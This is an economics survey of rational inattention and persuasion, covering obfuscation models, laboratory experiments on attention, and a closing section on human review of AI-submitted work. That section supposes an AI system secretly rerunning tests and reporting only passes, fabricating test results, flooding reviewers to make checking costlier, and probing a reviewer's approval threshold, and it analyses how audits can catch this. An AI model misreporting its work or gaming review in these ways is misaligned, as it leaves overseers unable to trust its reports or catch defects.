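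A seller's incentive to explain his product clearly depends on what the consumer would do if she learned nothing. If she wouldn't buy, information can only help him, so he tries to be clear. If she would buy anyway, information can only lose him the sale, so he makes no effort to explain and benefits when another seller distracts her.

Persson then lets many sellers, some with good offers and some with bad, pay to send the consumer a pitch. She has time to consider only two offers properly, and skimming the pitches to choose those two also takes effort. When sending a pitch is expensive, only sellers with good offers send one, so she can pick at random. As sending gets cheaper, more good offers arrive and she benefits from the choice. If it gets cheaper still, sellers with bad offers also send pitches, and she has to skim.

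For example, suppose there are 10 good offers, each worth 1 more to her than a bad one, and skimming a pitch lowers her payoff by 0.02. Skimming is worthwhile as long as at least about 2% of the pitches are for good offers, so once there are more than about 500 pitches, she does better to pick at random, and she will almost always pick a bad offer. Persson calls this information overload, where the consumer receives more information, processes less of it and is worse off. Each seller ignores the fact that his pitch makes the good offers harder to find, much as a driver ignores the delay he causes others.

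Jain and Whitmeyer's doctor avoids this problem because she has only two companies to consider and both drugs look equally promising. A second sender gives her a substitute source of information, while Persson's consumer has to rule out each additional sender. Whether competition helps an inattentive receiver therefore depends partly on how easily she can tell which senders are worth her time.

### Hiding a fact by disclosing it

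A single firm can create the same overload on purpose. Suppose a regulator requires a credit card company to disclose an unattractive feature of its card. In Persson's model, the company can comply and still keep customers from noticing the feature by disclosing it along with many irrelevant details. The customer can't skip the irrelevant details, because she can't tell which ones matter without examining them, so she stops looking. Under Bloedel and Segal's cost, by contrast, a customer could always read the retailer's detailed descriptions as if they were simpler.

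Persson argues that a firm required to disclose information in a clear format can respond by making the product itself more complicated. Suppose the value of a contract depends mostly on one clause. A customer who reads that clause may change her mind about signing. If the firm spreads the same total value over a hundred clauses and she has time to read two, nothing she finds in them is likely to outweigh her general impression, so the disclosure probably won't affect her decision even if every clause is relevant and clearly written. Persson concludes that regulators may have to restrict how firms design products, as well as how they describe them.

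### A sender who sets the price of attention

Linhares and Monte (2023), in *Stealth Startups, Clauses, and Add-ons*, isolate the effect of making information harder to get. Their sender chooses only λ, the receiver's cost per nat of learning about the state, and she then learns as much as she likes. There are two states and two actions, and the sender sets λ before he knows the state. The stealth startups in the title are ones that raise money while keeping their product secret.

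Suppose a startup has a 20% chance of success. An investor gains 3 if she backs a success, loses 1 if she backs a failure and gets 0 if she doesn't invest, so she invests only if she thinks the chance of success is at least 25%. The founder wants her to invest whether or not the startup will succeed.

| Price of learning λ | Successes backed, per 100 startups | Failures backed, per 100 startups | Investment rate | Investor's payoff after costs |
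|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20% | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 3 | 23% | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 14 | 29% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 9 | 15 | 24% | 0.04 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | 13% | 0.01 |
| 7.2 or more | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The founder does best when the price of learning is about 1.5. The investor minds missing a success three times as much as backing a failure, so when learning gets harder, she mostly responds by tolerating more failures. Raising the price from 0 to 1.5 leads her to back 14 more failures and only 5 fewer successes. At higher prices she learns so little that she rarely becomes optimistic enough to invest. *Strategic Obfuscation* (Linhares and Monte, 2025, revised version) describes a firm doing the same to consumers. The firm encourages them to learn part of the truth, which keeps up sales but leads to mistakes.

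The founder would have no use for a moderate price if the investor minded both mistakes equally. When the sender wants the same action in every state, Linhares and Monte show that his best price depends on two beliefs, the receiver's prior and the belief at which she would agree:

- If she would agree without learning anything, he should make learning so expensive that she doesn't try. This is the case for complete secrecy.
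- If she would refuse without learning anything but needs a belief below 1/2 to agree, he should choose a moderate price. Linhares and Monte call this receiver gullible.
- If she would refuse without learning anything and needs a belief of 1/2 or more, he should make learning free.

The judge belongs in the last group. If she could learn directly about guilt, a prosecutor who controlled only how hard it was to learn would make learning effortless and win convictions against 30% of defendants. Persson's seller, who makes no effort to explain when the customer would buy anyway, behaves like the sender in the first group.

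How much the founder gains from a moderate price depends on the investor's cost function. If the cost were measured by residual variance instead of entropy, the founder could raise the investment rate to 40%. Under either cost function, setting the price is much less effective than controlling the evidence. If the founder could design the evidence and the investor could read it without effort, the investor would invest 80% of the time. Linhares and Monte prove that setting the price never gives the sender more than free persuasion would.

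A sender who controls the evidence has less reason to make it hard to read. The prosecutor never gained from a higher cost of reading his file, because he could leave out whatever he didn't want the judge to know. When the judge could gather her own evidence, raising the cost of gathering it never hurt the prosecutor and usually helped him. A seller in the same position would write a clear brochure and make the product hard for others to test.

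The assumption that the sender doesn't know the state when he sets the cost of information matters a great deal. A founder who knew his technology was ordinary would gain from secrecy, but one who knew he had a breakthrough would want investors to look, so investors could treat secrecy as a bad sign. Linhares and Monte suggest that a firm may be uncertain because it doesn't know what its customers want. This is plausible for a new product, but less so for the price of printer ink or a penalty clause, because the firm sets those terms itself.

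## Comparing the models with how people behave

A founder who makes his technology hard to investigate is relying on investors to respond to the effort of paying attention as the theory predicts. The prosecutor, the teacher and the retailer rely on their audiences to do the same. Most of the evidence on whether people respond this way comes from laboratory experiments, each of which isolates one or two of the theory's assumptions.

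### Whether people look harder when it pays

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed students at New York University and Columbia a screen of 100 red and blue balls. The students knew how likely each possible number of red balls was, and chose an action whose payoff depended on the actual number. They had no time limit and paid nothing to look, so anyone willing to count could always be right. Each student faced the same problem 50 to 75 times with the balls rearranged, so Dean and Neligh could estimate how often students chose each action for each number of red balls. The published version, Dean and Neligh (2023), reaches the same conclusions, but its figures may differ from the working paper's.

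The first of their four experiments tests whether people adjust their attention at all. If people instead saw every screen with the same amount of noise and then chose as well as they could, adding an option to the menu could never make them choose an old option more often, because the new option could only take choices away from the old ones.

The 28 subjects in this experiment faced two problems, in random order. One offered only options a and b. Option a paid 50 points for certain, while option b paid slightly more than that if there were 51 red balls and less if there were 49. Each point raised the chance of winning $20. Counting gained subjects little here, and most chose a. The other problem added option c, which paid 100 points if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51. This made counting worthwhile, and subjects who found 51 red balls had a good reason to choose b. When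 there were 51, subjects chose b 28% of the time without option c and 56% of the time with it. So people look more closely when the answer matters more, and the prosecutor relies on this when he strengthens his evidence to get the judge to read it.

People look up information less often when they have to give up more to get it. Freeman, Kimbrough and Reiss (2017) ran auctions in which bidders could look up a posted price for the item, but had to give something up to do so. As the sacrifice grew, fewer bidders checked the price and more overbid.

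Incentives can also change the kind of mistake people make. Dean and Neligh describe an experiment by Sandro Ambuehl in which people could investigate a transaction before agreeing to it. Higher payments for taking part in the transaction led people to skew their investigation towards agreeing, so they accepted more bad transactions and rejected fewer good ones.

### Accuracy rises too slowly

In the second experiment, 52 subjects had to say whether there were 49 or 51 red balls. A right answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards a $40 prize. If people weigh accuracy against any cost of attention, they should be at least as accurate when the reward is higher, and they should make sensible use of what they have seen. Dean and Neligh found no significant violation of either condition for 81% of subjects. They rejected the model in which people have a fixed capacity for attention, because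 accuracy rose with the reward.

An entropy cost gives a much more precise prediction, because accuracy at one reward determines accuracy at every other reward. The table applies the formula from the coin example to the average accuracy in the experiment.

| Reward (points) | Observed accuracy | Prediction from the 40-point result | Implied price per nat (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 53% | 7 |
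| 40 | 71% | 71% | 45 |
| 70 | 72.5% | 83% | 72 |
| 95 | 75% | 89% | 86 |

The entropy model predicts the same price in every row of the last column, but the price rises twelvefold. When the reward increased 19-fold, subjects learned only about twice as much, roughly 0.13 nats instead of 0.06.

Averages can exaggerate this failure. If some people find the task easy and others find it hard, the group's accuracy rises more slowly with the reward than the entropy model predicts, even when each member fits the model perfectly. But Dean and Neligh see the same pattern in individuals. In 221 comparisons of one person's accuracy at two different rewards, accuracy rose significantly too slowly in 66 and significantly too fast in 8.

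If we estimated λ from a judge's minor cases, we would therefore overestimate how carefully she reads the files in major ones. If she could gather her own evidence, we would also overestimate how much the prosecutor has to reveal in major cases to stop her from doing so.

The subjects varied widely. Some were right about half the time whether the reward was 5 points or 95, some were nearly always right even for 5 points, and others took more care as the reward grew. When Dean and Neligh fitted models to each subject, 29% were best described as paying no attention at all. A sender with a varied audience is closer to Dall'Ara's seller, who doesn't know his customers' λ, than to the prosecutor, who knows the judge's. Variation is also a problem for the teacher, because his edited lesson can backfire on students with a higher λ than he planned for.

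### Looking when there is no reason to

A prosecutor facing a judge who can check the facts needs to know which beliefs lead the judge to act without checking. In Dean and Neligh's third experiment, which bears on this question, 54 subjects could each win $10 by correctly saying whether there were 47 or 53 red balls. The prior probability of 47 was 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 or 0.85. Suppose that when the prior is 0.5, a subject's answer of "47" is right 70% of the time. Under any uniformly posterior-separable cost, she should answer "47" without looking when the prior is 0.75 or higher.

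At a given prior, between 27% and 35% of the subjects who should have stopped looking, according to the theory, always gave the more likely answer, compared with between 0% and 13% of those who should have kept looking. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but most subjects who should have stopped gave the other answer at least once. Dean and Neligh regard this as a lower bound on the theory's success, since someone who normally wouldn't look might do so if a screen were unusually easy.

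The theory was more accurate for the subjects it predicted would keep looking. It predicted that their posteriors would stay the same when the prior changed, and only one of six comparisons showed a significant difference.

People also buy too much information when it has a price in money. In *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* (2023), Diego Aycinena and three colleagues asked 72 people in Guatemala and 84 at Chapman University in California to guess whether a jar was red or blue. The two colours were equally likely, and 60 of the jar's 100 balls matched its colour. Subjects saw four random draws for free and could buy up to five more, at a price per draw that varied evenly between 0 and 100. They earned 1,000 for a right guess and 300 for a wrong one. Some saw all four free draws before deciding how many to buy, some saw two before and two after, and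 the rest saw all four after.

Suppose one subject has seen three red balls and one blue, with no more free draws to come. She believes the jar is red with probability 9/13, or 0.69. One or two more draws cannot put blue ahead, so she would have to buy at least three to have any chance of changing her guess. Another subject has seen two red balls and expects two more free draws. Her belief is also 0.69, but buying a single extra draw could change her guess if all three remaining balls turned out blue. She should therefore be more willing to buy than the first subject.

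| | Three red, one blue, none to come | Two red, two free draws to come |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price worth paying per draw | 6 | 16 |
| Predicted to buy | 6% | 16% |
| Bought, comparing different people | 35% | 54% |
| Bought, comparing the same people | 31% | 41% |

(The first two rows are calculated for a subject who maximises her expected earnings.)

As the theory predicts, the promise of free information encouraged buying, except when the draws already seen left the two colours equally likely, where it discouraged buying. In that case even one draw can decide the guess, so free draws are a substitute for bought ones.

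But people bought far more often than they should have. They didn't seem confused about the task, since they guessed the majority colour about 95% of the time. Aycinena and colleagues also measured attitudes to risk and found that these didn't explain the excess. Other researchers have suggested curiosity and fear of regret as explanations.

The first column of the table is closest to the model in which the judge sees the prosecutor's evidence and then decides whether to gather her own, although nobody designed the free draws to persuade. Almost everyone in that position should have guessed at once, but about a third paid for more evidence. At λ = 1, the prosecutor brings the judge's belief in guilt to 0.73 and convicts 41% of defendants. If a third of judges at that belief likewise gathered more evidence and learned the truth, he would convict 37%.

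### Cost functions that fit better

Dean and Neligh's fourth experiment tests whether some states are harder to tell apart than others. Its 23 subjects won $10 for correctly saying whether more than 50 of the balls were red. The number of red balls varied around 50, at its widest from 41 to 60. Under an entropy cost, 51 red balls should be as easy to classify as 60, but each extra ball away from 50 raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Hébert and Woodford's neighbourhood costs allow for this, and some version of them fit 73% of the subjects best.

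Neighbourhoods alone cannot explain the slow response to rewards in the second experiment, because it had only two states. Dean and Neligh tried two other cost functions. One replaces Shannon entropy with a measure of uncertainty that is steeper near certainty. The other keeps mutual information but raises it to a power, which they estimate at 4.2, so doubling the information learned multiplies its cost by about 19. Both fit the second experiment far better than Shannon entropy does, and about equally well.

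The choice between them matters for persuasion. The steeper measure gives a uniformly posterior-separable cost, so the sender can still use concavification, and the receiver still doesn't need to gather her own evidence. With the power of mutual information, neither result is guaranteed. The second experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. In the third experiment, where priors changed, the power of mutual information was the best fit for 43% of subjects and the steeper measure for 10%.

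*Attention and Social Learning* (2026) gives further evidence against posterior-separable costs. It reports that Denti found violations in Dean and Neligh's data, and that its own tests of different predictions found several more. The theorem that the receiver never gathers her own evidence is therefore better treated as an approximation. A prosecutor who relied on it should expect some judges to gather evidence anyway.

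### Attention when someone else is making choices

Almog and Martin (2024) ran an experiment in which sellers could try to influence buyers, whereas nobody was trying to influence Dean and Neligh's subjects. The seller knew whether a product was worth 100 or 50 to the buyer. A product worth 100 always had a price of 50, and the seller chose how often to charge 50 instead of 25 for a product worth 50. The buyer saw the price but had to add up 20 numbers to learn the value. If the buyer refused, the seller got nothing in one treatment and 20 in the other. Each of the 238 subjects set a selling strategy and then made 16 decisions as a buyer.

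Sellers who had the 20 to fall back on charged the high price for bad products more often. Buyers expected this and became more careful. At the high price, they accepted fewer bad products and rejected fewer good ones. Spurlino (2026), in *Rationally inattentive and strategically (Un)sophisticated*, cites the experiment as evidence that inattentive buyers respond well to a seller's reasons to deceive them.

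The fall in mistaken rejections is hard to explain with an entropy cost. With that cost, a buyer would reject at the same belief in both treatments. As bad products became more common at the high price, she would reject more often, and so mistakenly reject more good products. The buyers' choices fit a model in which the cost of an experiment doesn't depend on the prior, like the costs measured from a reference belief. That seems reasonable for this task, since adding up 20 numbers takes the same work whatever total the buyer expects.

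However, the buyers would have earned more by accepting the offers they refused, so they were not simply maximising their earnings. Almog and Martin could make sense of these choices only by assuming that buyers dislike accepting unfair offers.

Predicting how closely someone else will examine information seems much harder than predicting a price. In Spurlino's own experiment, two players decide whether to accept a deal that is good for one of them and bad for the other, and it goes ahead only if both accept. An opponent who can easily tell which deals are which will mostly accept those that are bad for the player, so the player should concentrate on rejecting them. Spurlino gave each player an easy or a hard version of a task like Dean and Neligh's and told them how hard their opponent's version was. The vast majority behaved the same way whether the opponent's task was easy or hard.

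Spurlino then replaced the opponent with a computer that copied the average human player's choices, and showed subjects the computer's strategy. The subjects now adjusted their attention. They could respond to a well-informed opponent but had trouble working out how well informed a human opponent would be.

A sender has to make that kind of prediction whenever the receiver's attention is costly. Spurlino's players got no feedback, however, whereas a company that sends the same brochure to thousands of customers can find out how many read it. The result is more worrying for a prosecutor or founder who has to persuade one person once.

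Receivers may also fail to attend to information as they intended. *Planned vs. Actual Attention* reports an experiment in which eye-tracking showed that subjects divided their time between two games differently from how they had planned. A model could therefore correctly describe how closely a judge intends to read a file and still be wrong about how closely she reads it.

Spurlino describes two experiments in which senders could make information harder to process, as Linhares and Monte's founder does. Geoffroy de Clippel and Kareen Rozen found that senders and receivers respond well to each other's incentives. In an experiment by Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, senders made their disclosures more complicated than the theory predicts and profited from it, probably because receivers failed to ask why a sender would choose a complicated report. When a founder already knows his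 technology is ordinary, investors should treat his secrecy as a bad sign, but this experiment suggests they may not.

### Whether senders use their power to commit

Commitment can make a sender reveal more if he could otherwise lie, and less if he could otherwise only show proof or stay silent. Suppose the prosecutor knows whether the defendant is guilty and can't commit. If he can say anything, he always claims guilt, and the judge ignores him. If he can only show proof or stay silent, he shows proof of guilt whenever he has it, so the judge takes silence as a sign of innocence and learns the whole truth.

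| | He can say anything | He can withhold proof but not fake it |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 0 nats, no convictions | 0.611 nats, 30% convicted |
| Full commitment | 0.195 nats, 60% convicted | 0.195 nats, 60% convicted |

With full commitment, the prosecutor can reach the 60% conviction rate even if he can't lie. He has to commit to a strategy that looks foolish, staying silent about every guilty defendant and about 3/7 of the innocent ones, and proving the innocence of the rest. Silence then leaves the judge's belief in guilt at 0.5, and she convicts.

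In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested this pattern in the laboratory by varying how far senders could commit and whether their messages were verifiable. Commitment changed how much information senders transmitted in the predicted directions, reducing it when messages were verifiable and increasing it when they weren't. Fréchette and colleagues predict that with full commitment, verifiability makes no difference to how much the receiver learns.

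Whether messages were verifiable affected how much senders revealed, because some senders didn't take full advantage of commitment. Fréchette and colleagues call this commitment blindness. These senders revealed too much when messages were verifiable and too little when they weren't. In the courtroom, a prosecutor like this would show proof of guilt as soon as he had it if evidence was verifiable, and claim guilt every time if it wasn't. If a quarter of prosecutors did this and the rest chose the best signal, judges would learn 0.30 nats on average with verifiable evidence and 0.15 without it.

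Laws against faking evidence may therefore be more useful than the theory suggests. They are redundant when senders can fully commit, but with senders like these they increase how much the receiver learns. The teacher's edited lessons may also be harder to carry out than they look, because they require a well-meaning sender to commit to mislabelling some questions.

### Company forecasts and investors' attention

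*Disclosure and Investor Inattention* (Bertomeu, Hu and Liu, 2023) studies companies that decide whether to publish a forecast to investors with limited attention. Unlike the prosecutor, the company already knows its news and can't commit in advance to what it will publish. In most such models, the company would have to disclose everything, like the prosecutor who can speak only by showing proof. An earlier version, *Disclosure and Rational Inattention* (Bertomeu, Liu and Hu, 2020), considers two standard reasons why companies don't disclose everything. Disclosure may be costly because it helps competitors, or investors may be unsure whether the company has any news.

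The model predicts that companies disclose most often when investors are moderately attentive. If investors are paying almost no attention, even a good forecast has little effect on them, so a company gains little by publishing it. As attention increases, forecasts influence investors more and companies disclose more often. Beyond some point, more attention reduces disclosure, because investors become better at recognising unfavourable forecasts. A company with mediocre news might publish it if investors were likely to mistake it for good news, but not if they were reading carefully.

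To test this, Bertomeu and colleagues use the share of a company that institutions own as a measure of investor attention, since professional fund managers have more time and expertise for reading forecasts than most private shareholders. They find that as attention increases, management forecasts first become more frequent and then less frequent, as the model predicts.

Institutional ownership is an imperfect measure of investor attention. Institutions may prefer companies that are large or already open with investors, and such companies might forecast more or less often for other reasons. The 2020 version relied on ownership alone and presented its evidence as preliminary. The published article also uses events outside a company's control that distracted fund managers. For example, a manager dealing with a crisis elsewhere in her portfolio has less time for the other companies she owns,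 although nothing about those companies has changed. If their forecasts then change, attention is a more plausible cause.

The results support the idea that senders respond to how closely their audience reads. They provide less evidence about costly persuasion with commitment. The frequency of forecasts doesn't measure how informative they are. A company could publish more forecasts while making each one vaguer.

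### Separating reading from checking in the laboratory

None of these experiments combines a sender who commits to a signal with a receiver who finds attention costly. They therefore don't test the prediction that costly attention hurts a sender whose evidence the receiver must read and helps one whose evidence the receiver can check.

An experiment could test this with Dean and Neligh's screens of balls. In a reading treatment, the receiver would have to examine a screen to learn the result of the sender's signal. In a checking treatment, she would see the result at once and could examine a screen to learn the state. When the two states were equally likely, Dean and Neligh's subjects were right between 67% and 75% of the time, depending on the reward. For a prize of 1, this corresponds to λ between about 0.9 and 1.4.

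If we use the courtroom's prior and payoffs and fit an entropy cost separately at each reward, a sender in the reading treatment would succeed at most about 10% of the time. In the checking treatment, he would succeed between 40% and 45% of the time, compared with 60% if the receiver could not check and had no trouble reading. Even the excessive checking seen in the jar experiment would probably not hide differences this large.

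A third treatment could help explain why the sender reveals more when the receiver can check. In the *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"*, Fréchette and colleagues change the receiver's payoffs to raise the belief she needs before she does what the sender wants. An experimenter could use the same method to set this belief at the level that the threat of checking should produce, and see whether senders reveal as much as they do when the receiver can check. Spurlino's results suggest that senders might reveal less under the threat, because they would have to work out when the receiver would check.

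Testing whether easier reading can hurt the receiver would require different screens. In the courtroom example, easier reading hurts the judge only if λ is already below about 0.2 or falls a long way. Someone with a λ of 0.2 would be right about 99% of the time when the two answers were equally likely. Telling 49 red balls from 51 is far too hard for that, so the experimenter would need screens on which the difference was obvious after a short look, and enough repetitions to detect a small change in what the receiver earns.

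## Applying the models to a reviewer of AI-supplied evidence

An AI system submits work with a report on it, such as test results or an explanation, and a human reviewer with little time approves or rejects the work. This case resembles the courtroom. The sender is the system and whoever trained it or set it to work, and the receiver is the reviewer. Whether the resemblance is close enough for the models to be useful depends on a few modelling choices.

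### Choosing the model

The first step is to define the state, most simply as whether the work is sound or defective. Defining it as whether the work passes its tests would be a bad choice, because the reviewer could then never be wrong about anything the tests leave out. Two states are enough if the reviewer can only approve or reject and all defects do similar harm. If defects differ a lot, the state covers more than one issue, and even a well-meaning system might do better to leave some information out of its report.

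The commitment assumption is harder to apply. A system with fixed weights and fixed instructions produces each possible report with some fixed probability in each state, so it has a signal in the technical sense. But the theory also assumes that the reviewer knows these probabilities. She can estimate them by having the system report on work whose quality she already knows, though her estimates may go out of date when the developer retrains the system.

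The cost of producing evidence depends on its kind. A system can write a long explanation for almost nothing, while a large set of tests uses computing time that somebody pays for. Processing the evidence takes the reviewer's attention, and the price λ is best understood as the value of her time in its next best use, so it rises when her queue gets longer.

Finally, the effect of a high λ depends on whether the reviewer can learn anything that isn't in the report. It helps the sender if she can run the code herself, like the judge who can gather her own evidence, and hurts the sender if she can only read what the system gives her.

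### A worked example

Suppose the reviewer's utility is 1 if she approves sound work, −9 if she approves defective work, and 0 if she rejects. She then approves if she thinks the work is at least 90% likely to be sound. The prior probability that it is sound is 0.6. The AI system chooses its reporting rule to maximise approvals. The rule is fixed and known to the reviewer, and the evidence is free.

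If the reviewer can't check anything, the AI's best signal leaves her belief that the work is sound at either 0 or 0.9. She approves 0.6/0.9 = 67% of the work, and 10% of what she approves is defective. These defects cancel out everything she gains from the sound work, so she does no better than if she had rejected everything.

Now suppose that she can also investigate the work herself at an entropy cost of λ per nat. The non-learning condition of Matysková and Montes says that she approves at once only if her belief is at least

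(e^(9/λ) − 1) / (e^(9/λ) − e^(−1/λ)),

and the system's best signal leaves her belief at either 0 or this threshold.

| Price of checking λ | Belief needed to approve | Approved | Defective share of approvals | Reviewer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking impossible | 0.900 | 67% | 10% | 0 |
| 10 | 0.939 | 64% | 6.1% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.965 | 62% | 3.5% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 60% | 0.4% | 0.58 |

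As in the courtroom, the reviewer gains from the threat of checking, even though she never checks. If the system supplied no evidence, she would reject all the work without checking it at these values of λ and get a payoff of 0. If the system still left her belief at 0.9 when λ = 5, she would investigate and approve only 42% of the work.

A manager who counted checks would find none in either the first or the last row, although the share of defects among approvals differs between them by a factor of more than 20.

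A reviewer who can only read the report does much worse. At any λ above about 1.97, she wouldn't read even a report that contained the whole truth, so she rejects everything. At λ = 1, she approves about 37% of the work, and almost all of that is sound, but she rejects more than a third of the sound work because finding it takes too much reading.

### When a check is all or nothing

Many real checks are less flexible than this. A reviewer may have to rerun an experiment completely or not at all. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025) studies receivers who can each learn the state perfectly at a privately known cost. The sender's cost of evidence is proportional to the variance of the beliefs it produces. Receivers do check in this model, and lowering the cost of checking can leave them worse off, even with two states and two actions.

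The following example applies their method to the reviewer's payoffs. Suppose the cost of a full check depends on how busy she is and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum. Suppose also that an approval is worth 1 to the sender, and that evidence costs it 1.25 times the variance.

| | Checks cost up to 1 | Checks cost up to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief after the system's evidence | 0.27 or 0.90 | 0.60 (no evidence) |
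| Reviewer checks | 60% | 67% |
| Approved | 51% | 40% |
| Sound work rejected, per 100 items | 9 | 20 |
| Defective work approved, per 100 items | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reviewer's payoff after costs | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Sender's payoff after costs | 0.39 | 0.40 |

When the reviewer's cost of checking falls by one-tenth, the system stops supplying evidence. Without a favourable report, she may still find out for herself that the work is sound and approve it, and the lower her cost of checking, the more the system can rely on her to do so. She checks more often than before, but not often enough to make up for the evidence she no longer receives.

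The change in the sender's costs matters as much as the change in the checks. If evidence were free to produce, the system would have no reason to save money by leaving the work to the reviewer. So the reassuring table above applies to a system that writes cheap reports on cheap tests for a reviewer who can look into any detail. When evidence requires expensive experiments that only a full replication can check, it is unsafe to assume that cheaper checks will help.

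In Lukyanov and Safaryan's model, receivers can also share what they find. Wider sharing gives each receiver less reason to check. In one region of the model, it also makes the sender disclose more, whereas easier checking would make the sender disclose less. A company choosing between faster tools for its reviewers and a shared log of their findings therefore can't assume that both will affect submissions the same way.

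### Reviewers with more to review

Some reviewers at software companies are already in a similar position. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to code) at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Such a target gives developers and their tools nearly the same payoff as the sender in the example, who gets 1 for each approval.

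By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting about twice as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labeled about 90% of them as AI-written. Total volume had grown 3.1 times, because the company also had more developers, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
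| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. Given these shares, the number that drew a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, while the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 100. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

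This is hard to reconcile with a constant λ, under which a longer queue wouldn't change how closely anyone reads. It looks more like a fixed capacity spread over more work, but Dean and Neligh's results are evidence against that. A λ that rises with the length of the queue is consistent with both findings. If λ does rise this way, a system can make all of its work harder to check just by submitting more of it. In the worked example, doubling λ from 5 to 10 raises the defective share of approvals from 3.5% to 6.1%.

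The reviewer in the example rejects whatever she doesn't check, but this company's reviewers approve it. Developers merged 91% of pull requests at first and 85% later, so a reviewer probably starts out fairly confident. Suppose her prior is 0.95 instead of 0.6. At λ = 5 she would still check unless the system raised her belief to 0.965, so it has to supply some evidence, and 3.5% of what she approves is defective. At λ = 10 she approves everything without checking, the system supplies no evidence, and 5% is defective. An overloaded reviewer who starts out trusting therefore lets in bad work, rather than turning away good work as a sceptical one would.

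We don't know whether more defects got through at the company. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and all maintainability problems. The trends in review also call for caution because they come from a single company with no comparison group. Moreover, reviewers don't seem to have scrutinized AI-written code less than other code. Compared with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

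The automated reviews are hard to place in the model. If the reviewing system finds defects that the writing system missed, its review amounts to a lower λ. If it tends to miss the same defects, the human reviewer learns very little from its approval, and may be worse off relying on it than knowing that the work has not been checked.

### Help that changes the mistakes

Even an accurate and disinterested system affects where people direct their attention. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, model a rationally inattentive person who gets accurate but incomplete information from a machine without effort. They prove that the machine's information always improves her overall accuracy, though it can make some kinds of error more common and lead her to work harder.

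Suppose a program is fit for release only if it is both secure and useful. Sixty per cent of programs are secure, and half of those are also useful. A machine can tell without error whether a program is secure. The reviewer gets 1 for correctly releasing or rejecting a program and loses λ = 1 for each nat of information she processes. The formula that Boyacı and colleagues use for her choices gives these results.

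| | Without the machine | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 73% | 84% |
| Unfit programs released, per 100 | 1.8 | 8.1 |
| Fit programs rejected, per 100 | 25.1 | 8.1 |
| Attention (nats per program) | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Without the machine, the reviewer thinks each program has only a 30% chance of being fit, so she rejects nearly all of them after a glance. Once the machine has removed the insecure ones, the rest have a 50% chance. They are now worth a closer look, but she also releases many more unfit programs. This is acceptable to her because she minds releasing an unfit program as much as rejecting a fit one, but it may not be acceptable to the programs' users. This theoretical result doesn't depend on anyone trying to persuade her.

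### A reporting rule that nobody announced

The worked example assumed that the reviewer knows how the system reports. Suppose instead that the system runs a test up to three times and submits the first pass without telling the reviewer, who believes that every pass comes from a single run. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies a similar sender, who obtains several signals and then chooses which one to reveal. In our example, sound work always passes, and defective work passes a single run at the rate that produces the beliefs in the first table.

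| Price of checking λ | Defective share, one run | Defective share, up to three runs | Reviewer's payoff, up to three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking impossible | 10% | 22% | −0.92 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 9.3% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.53 |

In the first row the system gets 77% of its work approved. With full commitment it could get only 67%, which is the most any sender can get in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. That limit depends on the reviewer drawing the right conclusion from what she sees, so it doesn't apply if she is mistaken about the rule.

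Her ability to check does not protect her directly either. She thinks the work is 96.5% likely to be sound, so at λ = 5 she approves it at once and never finds out that the rule has changed. The threat of checking helps her indirectly, because it had already forced the system to offer stronger evidence than it would need to bring her belief to 0.9. At λ = 2, enough of that extra strength remains after the reruns to protect her.

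The prediction that she need never check therefore fails once she is uncertain which rule the system follows, because occasional audits that look wasteful for any single item can be worthwhile as a test of the system. If she fully checked 100 randomly chosen approved items at λ = 5, she would expect to find three or four defects under the announced rule and about nine under the other. At λ = 2 she would expect less than one and just over one, respectively, so she would need a much larger sample to distinguish the rules.

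It isn't clear how closely AI systems follow the theory when they act as senders. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) had language models try to persuade other language models on disputed claims, and found that larger models disclosed information more as the theory predicts. *Information Bargaining* (2025) ran models through 87 persuasion settings, 62 of which had known theoretical solutions. Only two of the five models tested, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, came close enough to those solutions to qualify for the main experiments. Because they were selected for agreeing with the theory, their further agreement is hardly independent support for it. These models are also old by now, and the receivers in both papers were models too.

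A system that meets the same reviewer often enough may learn to persuade her without knowing the theory. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) considers a sender facing a receiver who also learns from outside sources that the sender can't see. If those sources work the same way every time and she has only two actions, the sender can work out how to persuade her by watching what she does and searching for the points where her action changes, halving the range with each step. In the worked example, this kind of search could narrow the belief she needs from between 0.9 and 1 to a range of less than 0.001 in seven steps. The result depends on her habits staying fixed, so reviewers have a reason to vary what they check.

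### Evidence that may be false

Most of these models assume that the sender can withhold or blur evidence but can't invent it, but an AI system can report a test it never ran. Suppose it follows the announced rule except that it declares a pass for some of the defective work that should have failed, and the reviewer doesn't know. She does as well as she would by rejecting everything if one defective item in six gets a passing report. If she can't check, the announced rule already passes that many, so any fabrication leaves her worse off. At λ = 5 she can tolerate fabricated passes for 12% of the defective work that should have failed, and at λ = 2 for 16%.

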